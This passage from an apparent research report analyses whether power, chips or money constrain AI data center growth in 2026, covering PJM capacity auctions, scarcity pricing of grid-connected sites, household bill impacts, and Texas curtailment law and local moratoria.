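| Second | 190 MW | 150 MW | 150 MW | Power |
| Third | 280 MW | 350 MW | 280 MW | Chips |
| Fourth | 370 MW | 350 MW | 350 MW | Power |

A journalist who visited in the second quarter would find 40 MW worth of chips in a warehouse, and one who visited in the third would find 70 MW of unused power. Neither could tell from one visit whether the company had planned badly, so Amazon's defense of its warehouses is plausible. Judging it fully would require knowing how long the racks stay there, which Amazon has not said.

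The tighter limit also varies by place. PJM is already short of generating capacity by its own standard, while the shortage in West Texas may be of electricians. China builds power plants much faster than the United States but has fewer and worse AI chips. The limits can also change quickly. In August 2026 the governor of Texas ordered an audit of every data center seeking a grid connection. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that nearly 50 GW of projects were exposed to the resulting pause, according to Data Center World.

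The total supply of chips or power may not limit a single developer, because most of the world's AI computing capacity serves someone other than the leading developers. OpenAI or Anthropic can grow faster than the world's supply by outbidding other users for existing capacity. Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, as the leading developers take up a much larger share. Their growth would then depend more directly on how quickly the world can add computing capacity.

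### Epoch AI's case that power is a smaller obstacle

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) is the most detailed argument against treating electricity as the main limit. It argues that American power supply has barely grown for decades because Americans didn't need much more, not because the country can't build, as many people conclude. If supply had been unable to grow with demand, electricity prices should have risen faster than other prices, and over twenty years they hardly did.

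Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to require 30–80 GW by 2030, and assumed 100 GW to be cautious. That is about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. Adding that much over four or five years would require capacity to grow by 2–3% a year, a rate the United States last reached in the 1980s.

Epoch AI then looked for 100 GW in three places:

- **Gas.** The production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens alone add up to more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. Those turbines are for the whole world, and the American market provided 20–40% of the big manufacturers' revenue. Grid planners would count about 80% of a gas plant's rated output.
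- **Solar.** At the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, the United States would install 200 GW in five years. Epoch AI divides this by five to allow for nights and clouds, which leaves 40 GW.
- **Flexible demand.** Epoch AI used the Duke University estimate that the grid has room for 76–126 GW of new users that accept brief cuts.

Even if electricity tripled in price, it would cost far less than the chips, so companies willing to buy the chips will pay whatever the power costs. Epoch AI concluded that power problems would add months, not years, to construction. It thought companies complained so much partly because they wanted cheaper power.

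The total depends heavily on flexible demand. If 30% of the 200 GW of turbines goes to the United States, that adds 60 GW, or 48 GW after the 80% adjustment. If data centers get half of the new gas and half of the new solar, they have 24 + 20 = 44 GW. To reach 100 GW, flexible demand would have to provide the other 56 GW, and nobody has tried it at close to that scale. To reach 80 GW, the top of Epoch AI's own range, it would have to provide 36 GW. The argument works if the Duke estimate is roughly right, but it is weak if only a quarter of the room Duke estimated is usable.

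Data centers' willingness to pay is also a weaker argument than it seems. High prices won't deter them, but money can't quickly produce a turbine when every factory is full. A rich buyer can take another buyer's place in line, which gives AI a larger share of the equipment, but the total supply won't grow until manufacturers expand.

Events since December 2025 have supported part of the argument. Companies turned to on-site power on a huge scale, as Epoch AI expected, but the grid itself looks worse. Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the grid will add barely 15 GW a year of accredited capacity, net of closures, to serve all new demand. They expect less than 10 GW a year of new gas plants in 2026 and 2027, and expect spare accredited capacity nationwide to run out by 2027. Turbines and the transformers that connect power plants now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18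 months.

Power delays may be "months, not years" for the industry as a whole but longer at a particular site. A utility may delay one campus by two years, but a hyperscaler with dozens of projects can send the chips to another. This is easier for inference, which can run at many smaller sites. Epoch AI was less sure about training runs that might need 4–16 GW in one place by 2030, though it noted that developers could split them across sites.

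### How many data centers are late

If power were severely limiting AI, many data centers should be opening late. Reports from 2026 on such delays are hard to reconcile. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), using figures from the research firm Sightline, reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been delayed. Sightline's database contained only nine cancellations. A later claim, based on reporting by Bloomberg and repeated in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026), was that about half of the American data centers due in 2026 would be late or canceled.

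SemiAnalysis rejected the claim. It reviews each site many times a year, and over six months its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease. It expects the United States to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, expects 14–16 GW and was still watching about 2 GW of projects on land that had not yet been cleared.

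A forecast can stay stable even when many projects are late. Suppose companies announce 40 GW for a given year and an experienced forecaster expects only half to open on time. If that happens, a newspaper can correctly report that half the capacity is late, and the forecaster has nothing to revise. Counting projects also gives a small speculative site the same weight as a gigawatt campus, and a building that opens in January instead of December counts as late. SemiAnalysis's record shows that it wasn't surprised, but doesn't show that its 21 GW will open. Both it and SynMax sell their data, so each gains from showing that other people's numbers are wrong.

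The SemiAnalysis and SynMax forecasts differ by about a year of growth. SemiAnalysis expects annual additions to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, or 41% a year. At that rate, additions would grow from 15 GW, the middle of SynMax's range, to 21 GW in one year.

These forecasts can be compared only roughly with the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips needed up to 30 GW at the end of 2025, and the power needed by each year's new chips has been growing about 1.8-fold a year. On that trend, chips sold in 2025 account for about 13 GW of the total, and chips sold in 2026 need about 24 GW. If three-quarters of the 2026 chips go to the United States, that share needs 18 GW. The 21 GW that SemiAnalysis forecast would be enough for all of them if most of the new space is for AI. With the 15 GW that SynMax forecast, about 3 GW of chips would have to wait or replace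 older ones. The estimate is too rough to show whether chips or data centers were scarcer in 2026, but it suggests that their supplies were close enough for either to be the limit.

Project delays aren't a reliable measure of power shortages either, because some projects stall for lack of a tenant or a loan. Others face local opposition. Sightline found more than ten new proposals for moratoriums on data centers in a single month, and it expected local opposition to cause more delays and cancellations.

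### Money as a third limit

The largest cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash its business produces minus what it invests, was negative $7.6 billion over the year to June 2026, and Kalyanaraman told staff that it would stay negative for the next few years. Taking delivery of racks early reduces cash flow further, because Amazon pays for them months before they bring in any revenue.

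Amazon has looked for money elsewhere. In July it offered investors extra yield to sell $25 billion of bonds (Fortune). In October it planned to sell $8 billion worth of AI chips and lease them back (Deutscher, 2026). Jassy argues that the strain is temporary. Most server contracts run for five years, he says, and Amazon usually breaks even in three. It can also stop buying servers if demand weakens, since it orders them late.

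Amazon could still borrow in 2026, and another billion dollars would have done little to get a substation or a TSMC factory built sooner, so none of this shows that money was its binding constraint. Money may be the constraint for small cloud companies, which can have a site and a customer but no lender.

Money could become a limit for everyone if growth continues. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 84 GW in 2030, which would cost about $2.5 trillion at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. That is around two and a half times what the largest cloud companies plan to invest worldwide in 2027. Even with enough power, the data centers will not be built unless AI revenue grows enough to support this spending.

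### A delay is different from a cap

Evidence from 2026 shows that a lack of power stopped some large companies from using chips they already had, while other buyers couldn't get enough chips. CSIS goes beyond this evidence when it calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing. The Goldman Sachs remark that Mills (2026) used as a title, *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, goes further still. Power will limit AI for good only if the shortage stops growth rather than delaying it.

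*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) describes a path on which American AI data centers grow 58% a year, from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030 and 500 GW in 2035. If every project opened a year late, the country would have 32 GW in 2030 instead of 50 GW, but it would reach 50 GW in 2031 and keep growing at the same rate. If instead manufacturers and construction crews could supply no more than 30 GW a year after 2030, the country would have 200 GW in 2035 instead of 500 GW, and it would fall further behind the trend every year.

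Electricity could plausibly cap AI growth in the 2030s. Running constantly, 500 GW of data centers would use about 4,400 TWh a year, more than all American customers buy now. Horton, who used to work on energy policy for the British government, argues that AI companies would have to invest much more in energy infrastructure now to avoid that limit. But chip factories and lenders would also have to keep up with this growth, and either could fall short before the electricity supply does.

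The leverage of a site owner depends on whether power is delayed or subject to a lasting cap. If it is only delayed, the owner of a connected site can charge for an earlier start, but the price falls as competing sites open. Under a lasting cap, tenants would have nowhere else to go when their leases expired, so the owner could raise the price at every renewal.

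## What scarce electricity is worth and who collects the money

A company that gets a gigawatt of power a year early can earn many times what the electricity costs. But the power's seller can charge a large premium only if the buyer has nowhere else to get power soon. So far, most of the money has gone to companies other than the power sellers.

### What one gigawatt earns in a year

At $70 per megawatt-hour, a site that draws a constant gigawatt would pay about $0.6 billion a year for electricity. In PJM, the wholesale price averaged $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, including capacity and transmission, according to Utility Dive (2026). At that price, the site would pay $1.0 billion a year.

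AI chips bring in far more than their electricity costs. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) estimates that an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for over $15,000. A gigawatt runs about 590,000 H100s, which would rent for roughly $9 billion a year. Newer chips earn more from the same power. At 3,000 watts each, a gigawatt runs about 333,000 of Nvidia's B200s. At the October 2026 price of $6.01 an hour each, they would bring in $17.5 billion if customers rented every chip for the whole year.

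A developer can earn still more by selling what its models produce. Holbrook and colleagues write that a gigawatt of inference, sold to businesses by the token, can yield $100 billion a year at gross margins above 90%. At that rate, a $5 billion power plant would pay for itself in less than three weeks.

Company accounts give much lower figures. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, reports computing capacity of 0.2 GW and annualized revenue of $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 GW and $6 billion in 2024, and 1.9 GW and over $20 billion in 2025. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. Friar argues that more computing would have brought in more revenue. She may be right, but the steady ratio doesn't prove it, because OpenAI also buys computing when it expects sales to grow.

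Anthropic brings in more revenue per gigawatt. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic's capacity that quarter is less certain. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* gives 1.4 GW for 2025, and the investment research firm 22V Research (2026) assumes an average of 2 GW for 2026. If the true figure was between 2 and 3 GW, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $23–34 billion per gigawatt. This estimate is slightly high because it counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies' marketplaces (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

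Most of the remaining gap comes from how developers use their chips. 22V Research estimated that Anthropic would earn $45 billion in 2026 from 2 GW, with 60% utilization and half of the output going to customers. On those assumptions, only 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 GW would be earning money at any time, or $75 billion per gigawatt. The $100 billion figure is therefore plausible for a gigawatt of new chips that does nothing but serve paying customers, though no developer runs its whole fleet that way.

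| What the gigawatt produces | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour | $0.6 billion |
| Rent from H100 chips | $9 billion |
| Rent from B200 chips | $17.5 billion |
| OpenAI's sales, 2023–2025 | About $10 billion |
| Anthropic's sales, third quarter of 2026 | $23–34 billion |
| Inference sales at full use, from 22V Research's assumptions | $75 billion |
| Inference sales, according to Holbrook and colleagues | Up to $100 billion |

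The rows assume different chips, so the difference between two rows isn't simply one company's markup on another's product. Some figures also refer to IT power, and 1 GW of IT power can need up to 1.4 GW from the grid. Neither problem changes the main result that electricity is worth far less than what AI companies make with it.

AI companies can have high sales and still lose money. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and made an operating loss of $567 million. Much of what customers pay for AI goes to cloud companies and chip makers.

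### Why buyers would pay several times the usual price

Electricity makes up about 7% of an H100's rent and 3.5% of a B200's. It is also a small part of the cost of a whole data center. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 GW of computing, or $47 billion per gigawatt. Five years of electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour would add $3 billion per gigawatt, about 6% of the total.

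An H100 uses about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. That electricity would cost more than the rent its owner collects only if the price rose above around $1,000 per megawatt-hour, 14 times the usual price. High power prices are therefore very unlikely to shut down an existing data center.

A company that hasn't yet built its data center must also cover the cost of the chips and the building. Epoch AI thinks a 10–20% rise in total costs could stop some projects, because cloud companies have thinner margins than chip makers. Tripling the price of power adds about 14% to the cost of renting out H100s, assuming that cost is close to the rental price. For B200s, the power price would have to rise fivefold to add as much. A cloud company could therefore afford perhaps three to five times the normal power price, and a developer with Anthropic's sales could afford more.

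Waiting for power usually costs much more than paying a high price for it. Paying four times the normal electricity price for a year costs an extra $1.8 billion per gigawatt. If the B200s have already arrived, leaving them in a warehouse for that year forfeits as much as $17.5 billion in rent per gigawatt.

### How much a seller can charge

A buyer's willingness to pay depends on what it would do if the deal failed. The most a seller can charge above the normal price is

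highest premium = extra cost of the alternative + (years of delay × profit lost per year).

Suppose a site owner has a gigawatt connected and ready. The buyer's best alternative is an on-site gas plant that would cost $2 billion more over the life of the project. The buyer expects to make $5 billion a year from the gigawatt after paying all its other costs.

| Extra delay with the gas plant | Highest premium for the connected site |
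|---|---|
| None | $2 billion |
| 3 months | $3.25 billion |
| 1 year | $7 billion |
| 2 years | $12 billion |
| 4 years | $22 billion |

Ten years of electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour costs about $6 billion, and a buyer would be willing to pay more than double that to avoid a one-year delay. But if a supplier shortens the delay to three months, the site owner loses more than half of the premium it could have charged, even though the AI business is as profitable as before.

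The table gives maximum prices, and the actual price depends on competition. If another owner has an equally good site ready, the two will undercut each other and the premium may disappear. If two buyers want the only site, the price will rise until one of them prefers its alternative. A site owner therefore does best when several companies need power at the same time and nobody else can supply it.

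A buyer is in a weaker position once it has bought its chips, because a one-year delay then costs it up to $17 billion in lost rent, net of electricity costs. The ceiling rises from $7 billion to about $19 billion. A hyperscaler with other sites can avoid much of that loss, but a small cloud company with only one building can't, though it may also be unable to pay.

The turbine market fits this model because buyers can use engines and fuel cells instead. Even if the 46% premium for an early turbine applied to the entire cost of a $5 billion plant, it would add $2.3 billion per gigawatt, which is small compared with the sales a developer could make by opening years earlier.

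### Scarce power and concentrated chips

Electricity for data centers is scarce, but many companies sell it. In the PJM region alone, many owners share about 200 GW of power plants and other capacity. A data center developer can also build in another region or buy its own generators. Advanced AI chips are scarce too, but most of the supply depends on Nvidia and TSMC.

In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%. It keeps $30,000 and pays $10,000 to its suppliers, mainly TSMC, which keeps about half of what it receives as operating profit. Nvidia would make a gross profit of $10 billion on the 333,000 chips in a gigawatt data center, enough to pay for 16 years of the site's electricity.

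Customers are trying to weaken Nvidia's position by buying from other chipmakers. OpenAI has agreed to buy 6 GW of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips. The investor Tunguz values the deal at $90 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt for the hardware alone, so a second supplier has not made chips cheap compared with power.

Bargaining power can still be concentrated locally, because a town usually has one utility and an off-grid plant may depend on one pipeline. But a developer that hasn't yet chosen a site can make these local monopolies compete for its business, and their best customers have the most sites to choose from.

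### Utilities earn a return on what they build

American utilities generally can't sell a connection to the highest bidder. A state commission sets their prices to cover their costs plus an allowed return, typically around 10% a year on the money shareholders have invested. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on a substation and lines for a gigawatt data center, and raises half of it from shareholders. At a 10% return, the shareholders earn $30 million in the first year and less each year as the equipment depreciates. They would earn the same amount even if the data center's owner had been willing to pay $7 billion for an early start.

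Under these rules, a utility's profits grow with its investment, so it has a strong incentive to build more. It may welcome a data center, and it may prefer building a new line to a cheaper fix, such as making better use of the existing one. This is partly why state commissions review utilities' spending.

Because applying for a connection cost little, much of the scarcity value has gone to whoever applied early and could sell a prepared site at a quick profit. Holbrook and colleagues say cheap gigawatt connections no longer exist. The auctions proposed in Works in Progress would take some of this profit away from early applicants, and regulators could use the proceeds to lower other customers' bills.

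Utilities can demand protection against losses. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) reported that state regulators were starting to impose fees and financial obligations on technology companies. A well-known example is the large-load tariff of AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area. Under the tariff, which Ohio's utility commission approved in July 2025, new data centers above 25 MW must pay each month for at least 85% of the power they signed up for, even if they use less. This requirement lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year period to build up their load. The data centers must also prove that they can pay, and they owe a fee if they cancel.

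Under these terms, a data center that signs up for 300 MW and uses only 100 MW pays for 255 MW, which makes other customers much less likely to pay for lines that nobody uses. The tariff also discouraged speculative requests. AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW when applicants had to make a serious commitment.

A hyperscaler that is sure of its plans can easily accept such terms, because it would have paid for most of the power anyway. They are harder on a small cloud company, whose lenders have to trust it to pay for 12 years. Large-load tariffs may therefore protect households but also strengthen the biggest buyers.

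### Owners of sites that already have power

Bitcoin miners, which run large numbers of specialized computers to earn the digital currency, own some of the most valuable grid-connected sites. They secured hundreds of megawatts of cheap power before the AI boom. Their buildings usually need better cooling and more reliable equipment before they can house AI chips, but the sites already have a grid connection, which takes the longest to get.

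Published contracts show what tenants have agreed to pay. In June 2024 Core Scientific agreed to provide 200 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave for 12 years for about $3.5 billion, or about $1.5 million per megawatt per year. In August 2025 TeraWulf signed ten-year leases with the cloud company Fluidstack for just over 200 MW and $3.7 billion, or about $1.85 million per megawatt per year. Google guaranteed part of Fluidstack's obligations, which made it easier for TeraWulf to borrow.

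At these prices, a gigawatt of powered space rents for $1.5–1.9 billion a year, which is two to three times the cost of the electricity but only about a tenth of what the B200s inside could bring in. The owner also has to pay for the building. Holbrook and colleagues describe landlords who set the rent as a percentage of construction costs, so it follows the price of concrete and transformers more closely than the price of AI. Construction commonly costs more than $20 million per megawatt when an on-site power plant is included.

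Long leases also determine who gains if power becomes scarcer. A tenant that signed for 12 years in 2024 keeps paying the agreed rent while the value of its connection rises. Owners accept these terms because lenders want years of guaranteed income before they finance a building. Only owners with space to let or leases about to expire can charge the higher rent.

A site owner earns much more per megawatt if it also supplies the chips. In November 2025 the miner IREN agreed to provide Microsoft with computing at a 200 MW site in Texas for $9.7 billion over about five years. That is $9.7 million per megawatt per year, at least five times the rent in the two leases. But IREN also agreed to buy $5.8 billion of chips and equipment, so 60% of the contract's revenue will go to hardware suppliers, and IREN takes the risk that the chips will be worth little when the contract ends.

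Anthropic's deal with its competitor SpaceXAI shows how much a developer will pay for capacity that is ready now. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, according to the prospectus of SpaceX, the parent company, as quoted in Willison (2026). Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* attributes the whole payment to the 300 MW and 220,000 chips at Colossus 1. That would be about $68,000 a year per chip, more than four times an H100's usual rent, so a good part of the money is probably for Colossus II.

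In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. If that total includes the SpaceX agreements, they could account for up to $3.75 billion of it. This premium is the clearest case of scarcity pricing in AI, and it went to companies that had chips and the power to run them in the same place. Anthropic's long contracts could not meet the need because much of their capacity did not exist yet. Anthropic says its agreement with Amazon, for example, commits more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW, with nearly 1 GW due by the end of 2026.

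### Power plant owners in PJM

Independent generators have gained from scarcity without dealing with AI companies. Besides selling electricity, a power plant in PJM earns a capacity payment for promising to be available when electricity is most needed. PJM sets the price in an auction, and every plant that sells capacity receives the same price per accredited megawatt.

| Year, starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
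|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025 | $270 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | $329 (at the cap) | $16.1 billion |
| 2027 | $333 (at the cap) | $16.4 billion |
| 2028 | $325 (at the cap) | $16.4 billion |

Based on figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), a 1,000 MW nuclear plant that PJM credits with 950 MW earned about $10 million in capacity payments at the 2024 price and will earn about $113 million at the 2028 price. Its owner didn't have to build anything to get the extra $103 million.

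The totals overstate what customers pay. As PJM (2026) explains, utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price for that supply.

Competition among many sellers didn't keep prices down in these auctions because PJM needed all of them. In July 2026, plant owners and others offered 139,595 MW, and PJM needed about 145,100 MW. Any large owner could therefore have demanded almost any price, but PJM's rules prevent this by limiting what existing plants can ask.

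In April 2025, after a complaint by Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, the federal regulator FERC also approved a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, according to S&P Global (2025). The arrangement originally covered two auctions and now covers four. PJM calculates that without it, the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. PJM's market monitor, an independent company, estimated that the cap saved $13.1 billion in the previous two auctions, as Utility Dive reported. Together, these estimates put the savings at about $26 billion.

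According to PJM's simulation, the extra $13.3 billion in July would have bought only 77 MW more capacity. The simulation assumes that owners would have made the same offers without a cap, which PJM says it can't know. A cap can also discourage investment over time. Power companies can reasonably object that prices of around $30 in 2023 and 2024 gave nobody a reason to build, and that holding prices down now repeats the mistake.

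High prices have brought little new supply so far. The July auction attracted only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, less than 0.4% of the total. NRDC's *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM* explains that a plant entering the queue now could earn capacity payments in 2031 at the earliest. Owners also face heavy daily fines if they promise capacity and finish late, so most don't offer a plant until it is nearly complete. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because nobody knows how many data centers will be built and PJM keeps changing its rules. Until new plants can open, most of the higher payment goes to the owners of existing plants as scarcity rent.

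### Who pays on household bills

A gigawatt data center in PJM pays about $110 million a year for capacity at the capped price. It would pay $190 million at the $555 per megawatt-day that PJM calculated for an auction without a cap. The difference is less than 1% of the rent from its chips, so higher prices do almost nothing to discourage AI companies, but households and factories pay them too.

Suppose a region buys 100 GW of capacity at $30 million per gigawatt, for a total of $3 billion. Data centers then add 5 GW of demand, and the shortage triples the price to $90 million per gigawatt. The total rises to $9.45 billion. The data centers pay the full market price for their 5 GW, which comes to $450 million. Everyone else's bill rises from $3 billion to $9 billion, and the extra $6 billion goes to power plant owners.

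Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest capacity auction's cost to existing and expected data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total, or 46%, to them.

For the first seven months of 2026, the monitor put data centers' effect on capacity costs at $10.48 per megawatt-hour. An average household uses about 10.6 megawatt-hours a year, so this would add around $9 a month to its bill if its supplier passed on the full amount. PJM (2025) expected the capped price to raise some customers' bills by 1.5–5%, depending on how states and suppliers passed on the cost.

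Data centers explain at most 28% of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale price through this route. The price rose by $37 per megawatt-hour from the first seven months of 2025 to the same months of 2026, and the 28% assumes that the whole $10.48 was new. The monitor's $10.48 figure leaves out any effect that data centers had on energy and transmission prices, so their full share may be larger.

SemiAnalysis's *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) says power bills in PJM's region have risen by about 20%, mainly because of how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. SemiAnalysis rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimated that errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Works in Progress blames the slow connection queue. It reports that the $14.7 billion auction would have cost 63% less if PJM had connected just 30% of the renewable projects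 that had waited for years.

These explanations are partly compatible, because the monitor compares actual prices with those in a PJM without data centers, while its critics compare them with those in a PJM with better rules. Prices rose so high only because demand grew and supply was slow to follow, so each side can fairly attribute a large part of the same billions to the cause it names. SemiAnalysis sells research to companies that profit from building data centers, but other engineers can check its argument about PJM's model.

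Data centers can also lower bills where the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a utility's lines cost $500 million a year and its customers use 10 TWh, so they pay a line charge of $50 per megawatt-hour. A 300 MW data center running constantly adds 2.6 TWh. If serving it requires only $50 million a year of new equipment, the charge falls to about $44 for everyone. If it requires $200 million, the charge rises to about $55. A good large-load tariff can make the data center cover the increase.

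A tariff like AEP Ohio's can't solve the capacity problem, because the price comes from an auction that covers the whole PJM region. In March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring says they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. He proposes that data centers contract for their own new power plants, and that PJM hold a separate auction with 15-year contracts for those that don't. Data centers would then pay the high price of new supply, and existing plants would lose much of their windfall.

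PJM has moved partway toward this. In August it asked FERC to approve a special auction to cover its capacity shortfall. The plan relies on states to keep the costs from shifting to ordinary customers, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). Since June PJM has also helped large customers find generators willing to sign contracts of ten years or more.

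PJM's forecasts still include data centers that may never open. In November 2026, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction, the last one the price cap covers, until it had taken data centers out of the forecast. They said that going ahead could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

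## Governments that approve data centers and can order them to cut power

Rising power bills have made data centers a political issue, and many of the officials who hear the complaints can block a project. A county board that refuses a data center gives up some tax revenue, but its members may win votes. The board can therefore hold out longer than a landlord or a power company, which makes money only if it reaches a deal.

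### What a government can refuse, delay or attach conditions to

| Decision | Who usually decides in the United States | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | A few months if the zoning already allows data centers, a year or more if it doesn't |
| Water | Local water utility, or a state agency for wells and rivers | Months if there is spare capacity, years if the site needs a new pipeline or treatment plant |
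| State siting | State board, usually for the power plants and high-voltage lines that serve the site | Six months to two years |
| Utility commission approval | State commission | Up to 180 days in Texas for a data center that shares an existing power plant's connection |
| Tax breaks | The legislature sets the terms, and a state agency or local council signs the agreement | Weeks to months |
| National licensing | A ministry or national regulator in some countries; the United States has no such license | About a year in Singapore's first round |

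A company can seek several approvals at once, so the slowest one determines when the project can go ahead. A government can end a project at a site by refusing a zoning or water permit, while refusing a tax break only makes the project more expensive. For a gigawatt data center with $20 billion of chips and other equipment, an exemption from a 6% sales tax would save the owner $1.2 billion, about as much as two years of electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour.

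The owner saves tax again each time it replaces the chips, so a state that grants the exemption keeps some leverage after construction. The state can also ask for a lot in return, because companies have no right to a tax break. But states have asked for fairly little. Virginia's exemption has required at least $150 million of investment and 50 new jobs, which a gigawatt campus can easily provide.

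### The Texas law on cutting power

Texas has the clearest legal power to cut a data center's supply. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, covers new users of 75 MW or more. A summary by the law firm McGinnis Lochridge describes three groups of customers that can face cuts:

| Who is covered | When the power applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers that share a connection with a power plant that already served the grid | In an actual or expected grid emergency | The data center cuts its use, and the plant's output goes to the grid |
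| Large users whose on-site generation can cover at least half their demand and does not export power | Before or during an emergency, after ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy | ERCOT can order them to cut their use or run their generators |
| Large users that connected after 2025 | When utilities are already cutting off firm customers | Utilities can cut them off too |

Section 39.169 of the state's Utilities Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Co-location of Large Load Customer with Existing Generation Resource*, sets the rule for shared connections. It applies to plants that were supplying the grid as stand-alone plants in September 2025, because a data center that uses such a plant's power leaves less for everyone else. It exempts a plant if the data center's parent company owned most of it at the start of 2025.

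ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposed arrangement, and the state utility commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or set conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved, so officials can't use delay as a threat for long. Neighbors and environmental groups can't take part in the case.

The commission had approved two arrangements by May 2026, according to ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026). One pairs a 265 MW data center with a 265.5 MW wind farm in Armstrong County, and the other is the gas plant and data center in Freestone County. In each case, the data center and the plant have 30 minutes to comply with an order from ERCOT.

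In a third case, in July, the builder Crusoe and its partners wanted to put a second, 260 MW data center behind the same wind farm. They argued that ERCOT would be counting the wind farm twice if it could shut down both data centers. ERCOT replied that companies could otherwise pair a huge data center with a tiny generator and prevent it from shutting down most of the load.

According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, the commission agreed with ERCOT. The two data centers must therefore be ready to cut a combined 525.5 MW. If the wind farm is producing 100 MW when the order comes, the grid receives that 100 MW and stops supplying the other 425.5 MW.

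Crusoe also warned that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission considered this a business risk that the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. The data center gets no payment for the cuts and can't join the programs that pay other customers to use less power. The same conditions will apply to any later owner.

The cuts may not disrupt a data center much. If ERCOT ordered 40 hours of them in a year, the data center would lose less than 0.5% of its operating time, and some AI sites already plan to lose 1%. The state also can't use this law to punish a company or to change its behavior, because an order requires a grid emergency.

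In an emergency, the federal government can also authorize grid operators to order data centers onto their backup generators. The Energy Department did this for ERCOT and other operators during a winter storm in January 2026.

### Moratoria and the projects they stop

Local governments have more often used moratoria, which temporarily halt approvals while officials write new rules. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. In September the board of Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center market, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

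Voters have mostly supported such limits. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters favored restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026, approving 27 that restricted or opposed data centers and rejecting 13 that would have helped data centers.

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new hyperscale data centers for up to a year. The state had hardly any, according to *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (Izaguirre, 2026), so the pause is weak evidence of what a state with many could achieve. The legislature had passed a broader bill that would pause permits for data centers of 20 MW or more and create separate electricity rates for them, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium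 Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported that in early December the bill was on its way to the governor. Maine's legislature had also passed a moratorium, but it was vetoed, according to Napoli Shkolnik's *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*.

The Texas audit affected far more capacity. Governor Greg Abbott's order of August 3 barred data centers from advancing toward a grid connection until the audit was complete. The state would refuse to connect any project that didn't comply, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

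The audit was narrower than the order suggested. Officials said it covered 250 to 300 projects in ERCOT's first study group, with 200 GW of demand (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

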